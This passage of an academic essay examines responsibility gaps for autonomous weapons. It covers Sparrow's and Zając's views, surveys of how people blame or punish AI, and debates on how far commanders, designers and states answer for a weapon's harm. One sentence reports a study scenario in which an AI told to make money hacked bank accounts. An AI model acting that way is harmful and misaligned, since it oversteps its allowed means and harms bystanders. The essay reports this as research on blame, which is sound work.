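Kraaijeveld's argument gives limited support to Zając's view that retribution has little value of its own. It removes one kind of evidence for retribution, but he allows that another argument might still justify it. It also has little bearing on the widow's question, because she may want to know who decided that her husband should die even if she feels no anger.

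#### Who people blame in Sparrow's case

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen tested people's reactions to a version of Sparrow's case. They recruited 398 people online in the US, Japan and Germany and analyzed the answers of 307. In the story, a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human called Woods in half of the versions, and an AI called EMEX2 that was "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. Each participant read one version and rated the moral responsibility of the pilot and the general on a scale from 1 to 7.

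The table gives the differences between the two versions as Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Moral responsibility | Higher when the pilot was | Overall | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | human | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Commander | AI | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
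| Pilot and commander together | no significant difference | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The overall figures come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. The published version gives the same effect sizes for the pilot and the commander in each country, and also finds no significant difference for the pair.

Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but they did not find the idea of a responsible machine absurd. Their average responsibility rating for the AI was significantly above the midpoint of the scale in the full sample and in the US and Germany separately, but not in Japan. They thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the AI or the human pilot did it. In the US and Germany, they clearly held the general responsible when he had sent the AI, but not when he had sent the human pilot.

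In their discussion, Kneer and Christen say that people partly excuse the humans higher up when an AI is involved. But in their own results, the general got more of the blame when the pilot was an AI. Participants did hold him less responsible for the AI's crime than they held Woods for his own. The result for the pair does not prove that people assign exactly as much responsibility in both cases, because a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

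Kneer and Christen take their results to support Danaher, but they asked about responsibility, not punishment. Someone can think a pilot is responsible without wanting the pilot to suffer. The 2023 draft also points out that the evidence that people are naturally retributive is more mixed than Danaher suggests.

#### Whether people want to punish AI

For the main study in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues gave 3,315 US residents a story from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human did harm. On a four-point scale starting at zero, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. Yet they mostly doubted that punishing a machine would achieve retribution or deter it from future offenses, though they thought the machine could learn from its mistakes.

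Lima and colleagues' study leaves it unclear what most participants hoped to achieve by punishing a machine. The researchers suggest that reform may be crucial, but participants who expected a machine to reform were no keener to punish it than those who did not. Those who expected deterrence or retribution to work were somewhat keener.

Newer research has not settled this. Ungless and colleagues found very little work on what punishment of AI the public expects, and they warn that the courts' response may leave victims dissatisfied, which they call a "satisfaction gap". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) studied blame instead. Fifty participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI far more than the user, with average ratings of 78.4 and 45.

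Surveys like these can help test Danaher's predictions about scapegoats and trust in the law, but they cannot establish whether a machine deserves punishment, or whether an army owes the families of the dead a person who will answer for the deaths. Medieval courts executed pigs for murder, and one sentenced a rooster to death for laying an egg. The townspeople might well have approved, but their approval would not have made the rooster deserve the sentence.

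## Whether commanders, designers or states can answer instead

Zając looks for substitutes for punishment because he agrees with Sparrow that no human can fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's crimes. But his proposal makes that claim harder to believe, because it works only if commanders can set a robot's goals and attach conditions to them. *Punishing Robots* describes such commanders as "genuinely in command of the system", and we usually blame officers for what a system does when they are in command of it in that sense.

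### A dilemma for Zając

Zając does not discuss this difficulty, which amounts to a dilemma. Suppose first that orders reliably bind the robot. If a commander tells it to clear a house without killing anyone unarmed, it will comply, and a commander who leaves out that condition can foresee what may happen. The commander has enough influence to restrain the robot, so we can threaten the commander with prison in the ordinary way. No responsibility gap then remains for the substitutes to deal with.

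If the robot can depart from its orders, as Sparrow's definition of autonomy allows, it makes sense to excuse the commander. But a robot that can ignore an order can also ignore the conditions attached to it, so Zając can no longer promise "perfect and assured compliance".

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had made a point like the first half of this dilemma in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013). They argued that a military robot with built-in moral limits no longer raises Sparrow's problem, so earlier proposals to build such robots avoid the problem without solving it. This is a fair philosophical objection, but avoiding the problem would presumably be enough for an army.

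Zając partly accepts that commanders can answer for their robots. In a footnote, he blames disproportionate harm on the people who draft the machines' rules of engagement. If an officer allows three civilian deaths in a house with one lookout, and the robot kills three residents, the officer is to blame. Yet in the main text he calls Sparrow's reasons for excusing commanders "undeniable for genuinely autonomous systems". These remarks are consistent only if the footnote is about harm that the orders permit and Sparrow's argument is about harm that they forbid.

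Real weapons will probably fall somewhere between perfect obedience and free choice. Suppose tests show that a robot ignores a ban on killing unarmed people in one mission out of a thousand. An officer who sends such robots on a thousand missions should expect about one violation, without knowing on which mission it will happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that such an officer controls the risk of harm, though not the harm itself, and that this is enough to make the officer responsible (summarized in Oimann and Tollon 2025, *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*).

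An officer who had a safer option, or never asked for the test results, can certainly be held responsible. But if the risk was low and every alternative was worse, it would be odd to call the officer a war criminal because one robot in a thousand shot a prisoner. So a gap remains, but it is much smaller than Sparrow's and covers only crimes that a robot commits against its orders after everyone involved has taken reasonable care. Zając's substitutes could make these crimes rarer, but nobody would be responsible for those that still occurred.

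### Commanders as supervisors

The philosopher Sven Nyholm denies that military robots act alone. In the passages Oimann quotes, Nyholm describes the robots as collaborating with people who start their missions, supervise them, and can change their software or withdraw them if they dislike the results. He compares a robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches and remains in charge, even if the child does most of the digging.

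The comparison works best when the parent is supervising the child. But Sparrow expects armies to stop supervising autonomous weapons closely, and an aircraft that has lost its radio link is more like a child whose parent is away at work.

The law already has a doctrine that resembles Nyholm's view. Under command responsibility, superiors are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Zając's substitutes fit this doctrine. When the subordinate is an aircraft, a commander might fulfil the duty to punish by grounding it and having it retrained. On this reading, Zając has described part of a commander's job, which provides another way to hold the commander responsible.

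Oimann has doubts about applying the doctrine to machines. Some lawyers think it requires a subordinate who has done wrong, and a machine that cannot act consciously has done no wrong. More seriously, she thinks a commander must have been able to foresee the harm. Officers train their soldiers, but people far from the battlefield largely determine how a learning weapon behaves, and the weapon may meet situations nobody anticipated. She warns that we could punish officers merely for their place in the chain of command.

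How far unpredictability excuses officers depends on what they have to foresee. No officer could predict that Sparrow's aircraft would bomb that particular column. But an officer might well know that aircraft of this type sometimes attack people who are surrendering, and would certainly know after the first widely reported case. Command responsibility is therefore weakest for the first atrocity, which is also the one that switching off or retraining the aircraft comes too late to prevent.

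Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, would often blame the people in charge even for a robot's first wrongful killing. They reject Sparrow's claim that nobody is responsible when child soldiers kill civilians. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But they think Joseph Kony is responsible for the people killed by the children his Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed. In their view, sending out a nearly autonomous robot that isn't competent to fight lawfully is as negligent as handing a learner driver the keys and staying at home.

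This seems right, and it makes a robot's unpredictability, Sparrow's main reason for excusing commanders, a reason to blame them. If a robot keeps learning in the field and nobody can say how often it will break the law, an officer has a reason not to send it. An officer who sends it anyway bears some responsibility, even if the officer could not have guessed which crime it would commit.

Other recent papers also trace responsibility back to people. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases a human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows from it. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once somebody presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the car's design to do without it. Calderonio argues that they did not decide to do this, because they were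 executing a program that allowed for such adaptation from the beginning. That is a reason not to blame the robots, but it does less to show that whoever pressed the button is responsible. Calderonio grants that it may be too much to hold that person entirely responsible for a result nobody could foresee.

### When everyone has taken care

A robot may still commit crimes even when its designers, regulators and commander all did what we could reasonably ask. Simpson and Müller think we can live with some of these crimes, at least when the robot's designers have fixed its goals, because we already accept similar failures in other engineered products.

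Their example is a bridge. An engineer designs it to withstand certain loads and weather, an official inspects it, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood brings the bridge down, nobody may be to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood would have done more good elsewhere.

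Simpson and Müller call the reliability we should demand of a product its "tolerance level". For an autonomous weapon, this level might permit, say, one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants. If regulators set the right level, engineers met it and commanders used the weapon as intended, nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths.

Drivers choose to use bridges, whereas the civilians never agreed to be near the weapon. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They compare the civilians to villagers who live below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers still gain from it if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

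The first condition rules out saving lives by shifting danger onto a few people. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths. One policy would reduce this to 11 deaths, but only by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000, and those people could fairly object. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest, leaving 10 deaths. This is unequal, but nobody is worse off than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy, removing the risk to their owner's soldiers and reducing the risk to enemy civilians.

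Cogley objects in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* that weapons which pick out tanks or armed pickup trucks are not the kind that worried Sparrow. He says they differ only in degree from existing systems such as Phalanx, which in automatic mode fires at any object within set ranges of size, speed and distance. He is right about Simpson and Müller's examples, but for robots with more autonomy, they answer separately that the people who deploy them are responsible.

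His other, more interesting objection uses the example of a battalion whose better training makes it safer for civilians than any earlier one, and as safe as anyone can make it. One of its soldiers commits a war crime. If meeting the two conditions settled every moral question, we would have no reason even to ask whether she deserves punishment, which is absurd.

However, the conditions could determine whether the army was right to send the battalion without determining whether the soldier is to blame. Simpson and Müller can say the same about a robot, except that the question of blame then has no answer, because a robot is not the kind of thing we can blame. Cogley thinks some robots could be blamed, so his objection is strong on his own view, but it is much weaker for Sparrow and Zając, who do not share that view.

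Peter Königs comes to a similar conclusion about AI in general. He thinks responsibility gaps may exist but need not trouble us much. He argues that they arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and that everyone still has a reason to take care because careless people can be blamed. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, so one that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody. Königs had anticipated this objection. He says that if the word "gap" implies a problem, he denies that there are any gaps, which would change his wording more than his view.

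Champagne also argues that makers cannot take care to prevent what a truly autonomous robot will do, since they have no say in its decisions. This is a better argument, but it suggests that releasing such a robot is itself careless, and if so, Königs can blame whoever released it. Champagne adds that nothing can really deter a robot that feels no pain. He does not mention Zając, who attacked that assumption five years earlier.

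### Volunteering for the blame

Champagne and Tonkens would rather find somebody to answer for these crimes than tolerate them. They propose a "blank check", in which a president or general publicly accepts responsibility, in advance, for whatever the army's autonomous robots do. This resembles scapegoating, except that the person agrees to it. A ship's captain already accepts something similar as part of the job. Whoever signed would also get the credit when the robots behaved well. If nobody were willing to sign, the army should not use the robots.

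The proposal would provide someone who fears punishment and can restrain the robots, at least by keeping them in the hangar. It is less convincing as an account of who deserves punishment. Courts do not let a mother serve her son's prison sentence, even if she offers, because she did not commit his crime. Oimann objects that such schemes settle who bears the burden of the harm but do nothing for the victims' resentment. If a robot killed a soldier who was surrendering, his widow would know who had agreed to take the blame, but that person would not have decided to kill her husband.

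Unlike the mother, the general chose to send the robots. But that choice makes the general responsible for the risk with or without a signature. The signature's added value is mostly practical, since it would make it hard for the general to deny responsibility later.

### Where Zając fits

Oimann sorts the debate by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. Applied to the positions here, her questions give roughly this picture:

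| Position | Is there a gap? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Yes, and nobody can close it | Armies must not use the weapons |
| Simpson and Müller | Not for nearly autonomous robots; for simpler ones, sometimes nobody is to blame | Regulate the weapons and accept a low rate of failure |
| Champagne and Tonkens | Yes, unless someone volunteers | No volunteer, no deployment |
| Nyholm | No | The humans in charge answer for the robot |
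| Königs | Perhaps, in some cases | We need not worry much |
| Zając | Yes | Control the robot by other means |

Zając's proposal does not close the gap, because it makes nobody responsible for the crime, but he thinks the gap does us little harm. His view is closest to that of writers who deny that the gap is a serious moral problem, though the ones Oimann discusses have different reasons. Some point out that human armies also kill people without anyone being accountable, and others regard the robot's killings as accidents.

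Oimann and Tollon think many of these writers talk past each other. Some ask whether a person meets the conditions for *being* responsible, such as control and knowledge. Others think our practices of *holding* one another responsible determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow in the first group. Zając accepts Sparrow's conditions, so the two disagree mainly about how much it matters when nobody is responsible.

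### States and the law

Sparrow never considers states, although international law already makes them answer for their armed forces. A state that violates the law of armed conflict may owe compensation even if no court has convicted a soldier. Simpson and Müller allow for such payments. In one of their examples, a company is justified in selling a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate, but may still owe those patients compensation.

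A government cannot go to prison, but if it compensated the widow it would be answering for its own decisions, because it chose to acquire the aircraft and send it to war.

In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

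Those quoted words conflict only with Zając's title. He does not hold the robot accountable, and an army that switches off or retrains an aircraft has not transferred accountability to it. The demand for human responsibility is harder for him to meet. If no human can fairly answer for a genuinely autonomous weapon, as he concedes to Sparrow, armies cannot use one without violating the principle. Zając could drop the concession and say that commanders are responsible for robots bound by their orders. He would then comply with the principle, but he would no longer need a substitute for punishing someone.

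The guiding principles are not binding, and states disagree about whether to adopt binding rules. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries then proposed negotiating a new protocol to the convention in 2027. Midway through a review conference in Geneva that November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favor of binding rules. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes the United States and Russia as reluctant.

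Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts will instead keep drafting until 2028, and the conference left it to them to recommend whether the text should have legal force.

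While states remain divided, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Zając (2024), in *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, splits it between the two sides. Defenders of autonomous weapons must show that the weapons can obey the law of armed conflict. Showing this for a particular design requires demanding tests, but one plausible example is enough to refute the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply. Critics who object on other grounds bear the burden, because they are asking countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan to give up a means of defense. Their reasons must rest on widely shared values and use standards we could also apply to other weapons.

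Zając does not say which side has to deal with the responsibility gap. He accepts that the law of armed conflict requires armies to hold war criminals accountable, so Sparrow's objection seems to be about obeying the law, which would leave the weapons' defenders to answer it. Zając could reply that the law requires trials only for criminals, and that a robot isn't one. Sparrow would then have to make the case himself, but he would be fairly well placed to do so, because respect for the enemy dead is widely shared and he already applies the same standard to anti-personnel mines.
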